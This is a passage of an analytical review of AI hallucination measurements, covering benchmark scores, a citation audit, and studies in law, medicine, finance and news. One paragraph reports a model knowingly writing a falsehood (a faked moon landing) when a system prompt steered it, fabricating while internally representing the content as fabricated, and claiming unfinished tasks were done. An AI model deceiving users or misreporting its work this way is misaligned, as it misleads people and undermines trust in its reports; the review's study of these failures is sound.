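When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Anthropic led on the net score because its models had low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's newest model leads on accuracy and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates.

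Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers for three models that led on the net score or came within a point of the leader:

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% |

The figures for Gemini 3.1 come from an older leaderboard than those for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1's, but its share of wrong answers was nearly the same. Most of the extra correct answers were to questions that Gemini 3.1 had not attempted or had only partly answered. Fable 5.2's share of wrong answers was half that of Fable 5.1.

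In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the jump to 67. Memorising the published questions probably doesn't explain it either. Models that had seen those questions in training should do better on them than on the private ones, but Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

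In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that grade the tests in its overall index, and scores rose slightly. A small rise between two dates may therefore come from a change of grader rather than a better model. The index is primarily in English (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), so its results are weak evidence about answers in other languages.

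A larger discrepancy is between the scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 57. One difference is that Fable has safeguards that can pass a question to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' overall index for the earlier Fable 5, mostly on science questions. If the rate was the same for Fable 5.1, the handovers could lower its score by at most 16 points, and only if every one turned a right answer into a wrong one. They probably explain part of the 14-point gap, and differences in questions, grading and settings probably explain the rest. A developer's own figure for one model is therefore not directly comparable with an independent tester's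 figure for another.

### Longer reasoning, search and supplied documents

Developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. On closed-book questions, results differ little among the highest settings. Fable 5.2 answered 77% correctly at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum, while its share of wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the setting above it. This is probably because reasoning can help a model combine facts or reject a bad guess, but can't supply a birthday it never learned. These figures cover only high settings, so they don't show how much worse a model does when it answers immediately.

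Search can supply the missing fact. OpenAI measured its rate of below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing enabled, and that rate is far lower than any share of wrong answers in the table above. But the difference overstates what search contributes, because OpenAI counted claims in answers to other prompts, whereas AA-Omniscience counts answers to deliberately hard questions. A fair test would put the same questions to the same model with and without search.

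Models also stick to a document more reliably than they recall facts. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 American and Chinese models in Chinese. It separated *factual* hallucinations, which contradict reality, from *faithful* hallucinations, which, despite the name, depart from the context the user supplied. Most of the models controlled faithful hallucinations better than factual ones. The "Thinking" and "Auto" versions of GPT-5 ranked highest overall, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind. Developers have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the difference between the two tasks may well persist.

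Vectara, a company that sells search software, runs a public leaderboard that tests how closely models keep to the source when they summarise documents. A classifier called HHEM checks each summary for content that the document doesn't support. The leaderboard ranks only the models tested so far. Vectara has moved it to a new dataset, and in May 2026 ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, still had no score on that dataset, according to CodingFleet's *ai model hallucination rates 2026* (2026).

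Longer tasks give a model more material to misreport. In an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Anthropic looked for *input hallucinations*, in which the model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or something the user wrote earlier. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier Claude models, and it less often claimed to have finished a task it hadn't. The audit rates severity and frequency together on a ten-point scale, so it doesn't give an error rate per claim.

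Anthropic also ran MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) pushes it to. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. When a system prompt steered it to, it would write, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but judged the request to be low in harm. Such errors don't come from missing knowledge, and tests of knowledge miss them because their questions are neutral.

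Anthropic found further signs of this with a tool that translates the model's internal values into plain language. It applied the tool to conversations that its monitoring had flagged. In some of them, the model made something up while the translation of its internal values described the content as fabricated. This goes further than Naboulsi's probe, which left open what the model itself represents. The conversations were mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had selected them because they looked concerning, so they can't show how common such cases are.

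### References from memory: Naser's audit

A request for literature has many right answers, unlike a short factual question, and a model can always add another plausible title. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for papers on 101 topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. The topics ranged from "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to "post-tensioned timber connections". One version of the prompt, which Naser calls the "seminal" framing, asked for the most important and influential papers. Another asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Each model answered every prompt three times, without search.

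The instructions told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only three papers on timber connections had to break one of these instructions. The benchmarks that reward guessing create similar pressure, but here it comes from the user's prompt.

A program looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three scholarly databases: CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It gave each reference up to 100 points for its closest match, of which 60 were for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser's main results count a reference as real only at 80 points or more. A second analysis also accepts near matches, from 65 points:

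| Model | References | No match at 80 points | No match at 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
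| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser's main result is a range of reported hallucination rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, but most of the references behind the higher figures probably exist. The program scores titles by word overlap. If a paper's title has ten different words and the model gives only the six before the colon, the title earns 36 of its 60 points. The right authors and year bring the total to 76, which the main analysis counts as a hallucination even though a librarian could find the paper. Some corrupted references also count as real, because a correct title and year earn 80 points even if every author is wrong.

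Naser checked the program by having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references. It judged all 75 references with at least 80 points to be real, along with 71 of the 75 near matches and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. Applying these shares to the whole dataset lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to about 17%. This estimate relies on a small sample and a language model's judgments, but it is a better guide than the headline range.

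The threshold also affects comparisons between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest rate in the main analysis, but Kimi K2.5 has the highest once near matches count as real. GPT-5-mini's improvement over GPT-4o-mini also shrinks, from 34 percentage points to about 7. Under both thresholds, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5, so a newer model is not always a safer source of references. The larger model did better under both thresholds in each of the two families that Naser compared by size.

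Naser also sorted the references that scored below 80 points by how closely they resembled a real publication. Near matches made up 58.3%. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, which Naser interprets as corrupted versions of real titles, and 4.7% were only loosely similar to a real work. The remaining 6.0%, about 2.5% of all the references, resembled nothing in the databases. Distortion was therefore far more common than invention, but the two are hard to tell apart because an invented title made of a field's usual words can easily overlap with a real one.

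### Recent papers, obscure fields and a control that forbade citations

When asked for recent work, the models gave references that could not be confirmed 74.1% of the time, compared with 55.0% for seminal work. The gap appeared in all ten models and ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Naser's explanation is that classic papers recur throughout the training data, whereas a recent paper may appear in few documents or have come out after the data was collected. This explanation fits the experiments in the previous section in which models invented fewer facts when their training data repeated facts more often.

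The differences between fields are consistent with this. The rate was 26.6% in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environment, and 50.1% in structural engineering. AI researchers post much of their work freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern within mental health in an earlier study of GPT-4o, which Naser cites. The model fabricated 6% of references on major depression, compared with 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

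Even the real references were skewed towards famous and freely available work, so a reader who deletes every invented one still has an unrepresentative list. Depending on the model, the typical confirmed paper had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, whereas the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed papers were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature in general.

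The published overall rate of unconfirmed references is 41.7%, but it should lie between the rates for "recent" references (74.1%) and "seminal" ones (55.0%). The most likely explanation is that the overall rate includes another part of the experiment, in which Naser gave the models lists of candidate papers and told them to choose five. Nearly all of those choices would be real, which would lower the overall rate. If so, at least 24% of the references came from the lists, since 41.7 is 76% of 55.0.

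The share of references that came from supplied lists could be much higher for the two GPT-5 models. The number of responses allows for 606 list prompts per model, or 3,030 choices if a model always picked five. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in total. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when they are confident, which would also produce short reference lists. But if most of GPT-5-mini's references came from the supplied lists, its low rate is weak evidence about what it writes from memory. The figures on famous and freely available papers would have the same problem, because they would partly reflect the contents of Naser's lists.

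Naser's claim that no model produces citations unprompted needs the most caution. None of the 3,030 responses in the control condition contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication. However, the control prompt told the models not to cite any papers, authors or references, so the result shows that they followed that instruction. Naboulsi's questions, which neither requested nor forbade sources, were a better control, and post-trained models still fabricated references in about a third of those answers.

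The audit covers mostly small, inexpensive models. Naser left out reasoning models such as o3 and the largest systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, because they might behave differently, and expects systems with search to invent fewer references. The rates therefore don't apply to Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, or to a chatbot that looks papers up. They are more relevant to someone who uses a cheap model without search, for example inside another company's software. (Naser also tested ways to filter out invented references, such as keeping only those that several models agree on, which a later section covers.)

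A real paper may not support the claim it is cited for, and Naser's program did not check for this. Anthropic's newest models still have trouble choosing relevant references. In an exercise where experts worked on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic observed the model "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance" (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Misused references may become a larger problem than invented ones as models invent fewer.

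### From test questions to people's questions

Fable 5.2's 12% error rate applies to questions that Artificial Analysis chose because they are hard for models. Someone who asks 100 questions, including five that hard, can expect fewer than one wrong answer from those five, while a specialist who asks 50 hard questions can expect six. The test doesn't measure which kind of user is more typical. OpenAI's figures from ChatGPT traffic come closer to ordinary use because they are based on what people really asked, but an average over all users would hide the difference between these two.

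Neither kind of measurement records what the reader did next. An invented reference does little damage if a student searches for the title and finds nothing, but much more if a lawyer includes it in a court filing. The scoring also gives all errors the same weight. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer about either a programming language or the law. Yet a programmer may discover the mistake within seconds, when the code fails to run, while a client may not learn that a filing deadline was wrong until the real one has passed.

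## Tests in law, medicine, finance and news

The tests in the previous section score short answers to single questions. Professional work is harder to score because a legal answer, a clinical note or a news summary combines many facts with sources and interpretation. Researchers in each field have set their own rules for what counts as an error, and many have asked trained professionals to apply them. Scoring this way is slow, so the samples are small and the models tested are often at least a generation behind current ones.

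### Law: real cases that don't support the answer

Between October 2023 and January 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, introduced AI tools that search their databases and write an answer from the results. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such promises by putting 202 questions to three of these tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research draw on cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, draws only on practice guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also put the questions to GPT-4, without search.

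| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |
| False premise | 22 | Which authority shows that a pedestrian who absorbs light meant for solar panels commits theft? |

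Twenty of the questions came from LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, and twenty from a bar exam course. Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the whole set publicly before testing the tools, so they couldn't select questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

People with legal expertise then graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but a partial answer with no false statements counted as correct. For correct answers, they then checked the citations. Suppose a tool correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this, the answer is *grounded*. If it cites nothing, the answer is *ungrounded*. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the answer is *misgrounded*, because that case is about police questioning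 and doesn't support the claim.

An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded (it cites a source that doesn't support its claim), and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded (it doesn't cite a source for its claim). The definition matters because LexisNexis promised only that the linked documents existed. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it described a real case with its real citation, but someone else wrote the opinion. A definition limited to invented references would not count this answer as hallucinated.

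| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | nearly half |

The last column is calculated from the others by division. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gives a complete answer. When it does give one, it is wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

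All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer, and gave the legal tools no such instruction.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more text that could contain mistakes. If errors occurred evenly throughout the text, Lexis+ AI's error rate of 17% would rise to about 26% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain about half the difference between the two tools' error rates. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the margin of error on 202 questions is five to seven percentage points either way.

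### Why the legal tools erred

The legal tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers to look for the causes of hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%.

Westlaw often found a relevant case but misinterpreted it, as in two mistakes that better search would not prevent. One answer cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of its holding. The Supreme Court had held that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not got back part of the loan money by doing so. The other answer attributed a company's promise about its customers' intellectual property to the court hearing a case against the company.

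Legal databases also contain many documents that were once correct but are now out of date. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Magesh and colleagues count a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they accept that it might still help a lawyer begin research.

In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after it has written the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw's own system flags as bad law. If so, this safeguard makes some errors harder to find, because lawyers get no citation for the claims they most need to check.

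The tools did well on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the mistaken assumption, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer. The tools made more errors on ordinary questions, such as those from the bar exam.

### The vendors' objections and later evidence

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. That was a fair objection to the comparison between companies, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted access only after publication. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that,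 in the new test, the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as its rival.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The company used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

Part of the gap between 90% and 42% arises because the 42% excludes incomplete answers as well as hallucinated ones; 67% of Westlaw's answers contained no hallucination. The choice of questions may explain much of the rest. Thomson Reuters said its figure reflected how customers use the product, whereas Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, including many about overturned cases and disagreements between courts. They state that their rates do not estimate the share of errors in all legal queries.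 They were testing the vendors' claim that search had solved the problem of hallucination, and they found that it had not.

LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter at Law360 Pulse, that nobody had contacted it before the study and that its internal research showed a lower rate. Magesh and colleagues noted that no legal AI company had published evidence for its claims. They also accepted that their grading is open to some dispute. When a fourth reader independently graded 48 of the answers, the new grade matched the original in 85.4% of cases.

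The 2024 rates no longer describe the products on sale. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the researchers finished testing the first. Even so, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeated the old figures to lawyers in April, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gave 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate for such tools in June.

Newer models have not removed the problem. In the 2026 test by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, a GPT-5 system with retrieval made an unsupported claim in about one in five answers on European data protection law. That rate is close to Lexis+ AI's 17%, but the two tests used different questions and grading rules.

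Retrieval can also fail because the database itself contains a fake. In June 2023, a New York judge penalised lawyers who had cited an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and attached a copy of it to the ruling. As the UNC Law Library recounts, both Westlaw and Lexis at first took in the full text and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, the companies had replaced the text with an image. (A later section covers how many such cases reach the courts.)

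### Medicine: statements missing from the consultation

A clinical note is easier to check than legal advice because it should contain only what came up in the consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, once with each of 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

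Two doctors compared each sentence of the note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
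|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major. But there were so many more omissions overall that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A doctor who checks only whether each sentence in the note is true will not find omissions.

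Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were *negations*, which contradict what someone said in the consultation. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients. Someone who was not at the consultation is unlikely to notice a negation there, because the opposite instruction would look just as plausible.

The rate of 1.47% is an average over good and bad designs, so it doesn't describe any tool that a clinic might buy. One version had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from the list. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total from all 450 notes, although the extra step should have made them more precise. A simpler version produced nine hallucinations.

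The best versions did much better. One had a single major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues say one prompt change cut major hallucinations by 75%, but that was a fall from four to one, which could easily be chance. They also tested the prompts on the same 25 consultations they had used to refine them, so performance on new patients might be worse.

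Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by humans averaged one error and four omissions. GPT-4's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions across all versions. This is encouraging, but the two studies may not have counted the same things as errors. Most of Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, which sells AI tools to clinicians. They also started from finished transcripts, whereas a note-taking tool in a clinic must first turn speech into text and can mishear a drug name or a dose.

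Other rates for medical summaries are often far higher. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for such studies, cites rates from 1.47%, the figure from Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%. The studies differ in the documents and models they used and the unit they counted. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on the removal of blood clots after a stroke. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. In 45% of the hallucinations, the model gave the wrong side for the blood vessel, such as left instead of right, in a sentence that otherwise read like the original.

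Long patient records give a model more opportunities for such errors. According to MDedge's *AI in Medicine*, the clinical AI company Mendel found at least one hallucination in almost every record summary by GPT-4o or Llama-3. A cofounder described summaries that stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who had allergies. A low error rate per sentence could still produce this result. If errors were independent and occurred in 1.47% of sentences, a 200-sentence summary would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

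Many medical studies don't count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two counted them. In one, GPT-4 invented 3 scores on a standard memory test, while the older LLaMA-2 invented 27. The other found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers, but with so few questions, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

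Hallucination rates are also high in treatment advice, which requires more interpretation than a summary. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* used stroke cases to compare single models with a system that divides the work among several model instances. The mean hallucination rate was 33.6% for single models and 20.6% for the divided system. In one case, the model identified the relevant patient details but gave the wrong recommendation because of something it had made up.

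### Medicine: repeating a false detail from the question

A model can also adopt a user's error. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted false details in descriptions of patients. According to Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination*, six models responded to 300 descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning or ignoring it.

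Omar and colleagues found error rates between 50% and 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average from 66% to 44%. Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice, made no significant difference. This fits the explanation that the models accepted the premise, because if random word choice had caused the errors, a lower temperature would have reduced them.

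In a follow-up, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt designed to reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

The newer model did worse with an ordinary prompt but far better with the protective prompt, provided the two prompts were similar enough to compare. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the false details, but it usually did not question them unless the prompt encouraged it to. A hospital that writes its own standing instructions could benefit from this, but a patient who types a question into a chatbot probably would not.

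Every description in the test contained a falsehood, so these rates measure how often a model accepts false information it has been given, not how often its medical answers are wrong. If one question in 100 contained a false detail, a model that accepted 65% of them would make this error in about 0.65% of all its answers. These studies did not establish how often real questions contain a false detail, and the share probably differs between specialists and worried patients.

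The test also did not measure harm. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* warns that one misleading phrase "can prompt a confident yet entirely wrong answer". That may happen, but the scoring would also count it as a hallucination if a model elaborated on an invented laboratory test and still recommended the right treatment.

The legal and medical results seem to conflict, but a difference between the tasks may explain why. The legal tools corrected many false premises, but there the false claim was the subject of the question, and two of the tools could look it up in a database. The invented medical detail was one item in a patient's history, and a doctor who describes a patient normally expects the model to take the description as given.

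### Finance: fluent summaries with invented amounts

Companies often fine-tune a general model on examples from their own field. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how this affects the figures in financial summaries. They made two main variants of Mistral 7B, a small open model. They trained one on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other on those examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

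All three models summarised the same 240 passages. Of these, 160 were artificial and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed companies submit to the US financial regulator. Half of the passages contained absolute amounts, such as sums of money, and the rest contained none but could include percentages.

Li and Liu sorted unsupported quantities into three levels by how difficult they are to detect:

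- *Overt* errors have a currency sign or code, as in "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find them by searching for the currency next to a number.
- *Covert-explicit* errors are amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract each number and look for it in the source.
- *Covert-implicit* errors suggest a quantity without giving an amount, as in "maintained stable debt levels". Detecting them requires an understanding of what the sentence implies. Unsupported percentages also belong here.

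The table shows the share of summaries that the automatic detector flagged at each level. A summary could count at more than one level.

| Level | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98% for the most heavily trained variant, but its detailed results give 90.8%.)

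Many of the detector's flags for the original model were false alarms. The detector sometimes treated a dollar amount as invented when the model had copied it correctly from a 10-K filing. It also flagged faithful statements that something had "remained stable". Li and Liu inspected these cases and estimated that the original model's true rate of covert-implicit errors was near zero, so fine-tuning did not reduce errors of this kind.

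In one example, a passage from a chip maker's filing reported that data center revenue had risen by 142% and gave no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142%. The variant trained on financial writing replaced the figure with 13% and added claims that were not in the passage: revenue of USD 1.3 billion, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a fall in operating income.

Li and Liu call this *template injection*. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of that variant's summaries, whatever the passage was about, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37%. The model had apparently learned in training what a financial summary usually contains, and it supplied the missing parts from memory. This differs from a wrong guess about a rare fact, because the passage contained everything the model needed.

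The cleanest evidence comes from passages without absolute amounts, where any sum of money in the summary must be unsupported:

| Overt errors flagged in summaries of | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| passages without amounts | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| passages with amounts | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |

The rise from 0.8% to over 90% is too large for any fault in the detector to explain. The effect of the calculation exercises is less clear. They made hallucination worse overall, but the increase came entirely from passages that already contained amounts. In passages without amounts, the rate of overt errors was slightly lower after the additional training, although Li and Liu conclude that the exercises made hallucination worse at every level.

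The additional training also used more examples, so Li and Liu trained another variant on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate of overt errors was 64.6%, well below the other two. This suggests that the type of example mattered more than the number, but the comparison is weakened because this variant often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented figures.

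Calculating correctly and reporting figures faithfully turned out to be separate abilities. In a test of 50 financial calculations, the original model got none within 1% of the right answer, while a variant trained only on calculations got 32% within that margin. But the original model wrote by far the most faithful summaries.

Two people checked a sample of the results by hand. They agreed closely on overt errors but much less on covert-implicit ones. The automatic detector missed 1% of the overt errors that both people had confirmed, but 47% of the covert-explicit ones. A company that checks summaries by searching for currency signs would therefore miss many unsupported amounts, and even a program that compares numbers with the source may not catch them all.

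The study is a warning about fine-tuning, but it can't be used to estimate how current financial products perform, because Mistral 7B is far smaller and older than the leading models and the training examples were artificial. Li and Liu note that other examples would produce other templates and that larger models might behave differently. A bank that fine-tunes its own model can repeat the most informative part of the test with little effort, by asking for summaries of passages that contain no amounts and checking whether sums of money appear in them.

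### News: wrong facts and bad sourcing

News changes faster than a model's training data, so an assistant usually has to search to answer questions about current events. In February 2025, the BBC published a test in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers and dates. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

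The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with the BBC on a larger scale and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

| Problem | Share of answers |
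|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem: a missing, misleading or incorrect attribution | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

The 45% figure used in many reports of the study is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, not only wrong facts. If 20% had a major accuracy problem, at least 25% had a significant problem of another kind and no major factual one. The shares with sourcing and accuracy problems add up to 51%, six points more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both.

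Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, but mainly because of poor sourcing. This does not show that it got facts wrong twice as often as the others. Poor sourcing is still a serious fault in a news service, since readers can't check a claim without knowing where it came from.

An answer based on a source can be wrong because the source, though once correct, is out of date. One assistant named Francis as the current pope after he had died. Checking that answer against an old article would have confirmed it, just as the text of an overruled case can confirm a statement about the law. Checking such a detail requires the source's date as well as its content.

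The two studies used overlapping methods, but the drop from 51% to 45% doesn't necessarily mean the assistants improved, because the second study covered more countries, languages and broadcasters, and different journalists judged the answers. Both studies used questions chosen by the broadcasters, and neither measured how often human journalists would make the same errors.

### Why the fields cannot be ranked

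The main rates from these studies look like measurements of the same thing, but each is a share of something different.

| Test | What counts as an error | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools, 2024 | A false statement or a source that doesn't support the claim | 17–33% | All answers, including refusals |
| Clinical notes by GPT-4 | A statement that the transcript doesn't support | 1.47% | Sentences in the notes |
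| Clinical notes by GPT-4 | A relevant statement missing from the note | 3.45% | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Medical cases with a planted detail | Elaborating on the false detail | 50–82% | Answers to cases that all contain a falsehood |
| Financial summaries by fine-tuned models | A sum of money flagged as unsupported | 82.5–90.8% | Summaries |
| News assistants, 2025 | A major accuracy problem | 20% | Answers |
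| News assistants, 2025 | A serious sourcing problem | 31% | Answers |

In the rate column, the figure for clinical notes is per sentence, so it doesn't show how many notes contained a hallucination. It makes the notes seem more than ten times as reliable as legal answers, but the study's 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each and contained 191 hallucinations in total. If no note had more than one, 42% of the notes would be affected and medicine would look worse than law, but if the hallucinations were concentrated in a few notes, medicine would again look better.

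The tests also define errors differently. A correct answer without a source counts as incomplete in the legal test and as a sourcing problem in the news test, while a clinical note needs no citations. One mistake makes a whole legal answer incorrect, but the news figure of 20% includes only mistakes that the journalists considered major.

The models and task difficulty also vary by field. The clinical notes came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, the financial summaries from a small model after deliberately simple training, and the news answers from consumer assistants with search. The legal questions were deliberately difficult, and the medical cases with planted details were designed to mislead. Any of these choices could explain a difference between two rows. To rank the fields, researchers would have to give the same model typical tasks from all four and count errors per statement under one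 definition.

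## Calculations and chained AI steps: what happens to an error after it is made

The simplest way to follow a wrong figure to its consequences is to enter it into a correct calculation.

### When a wrong figure changes a decision

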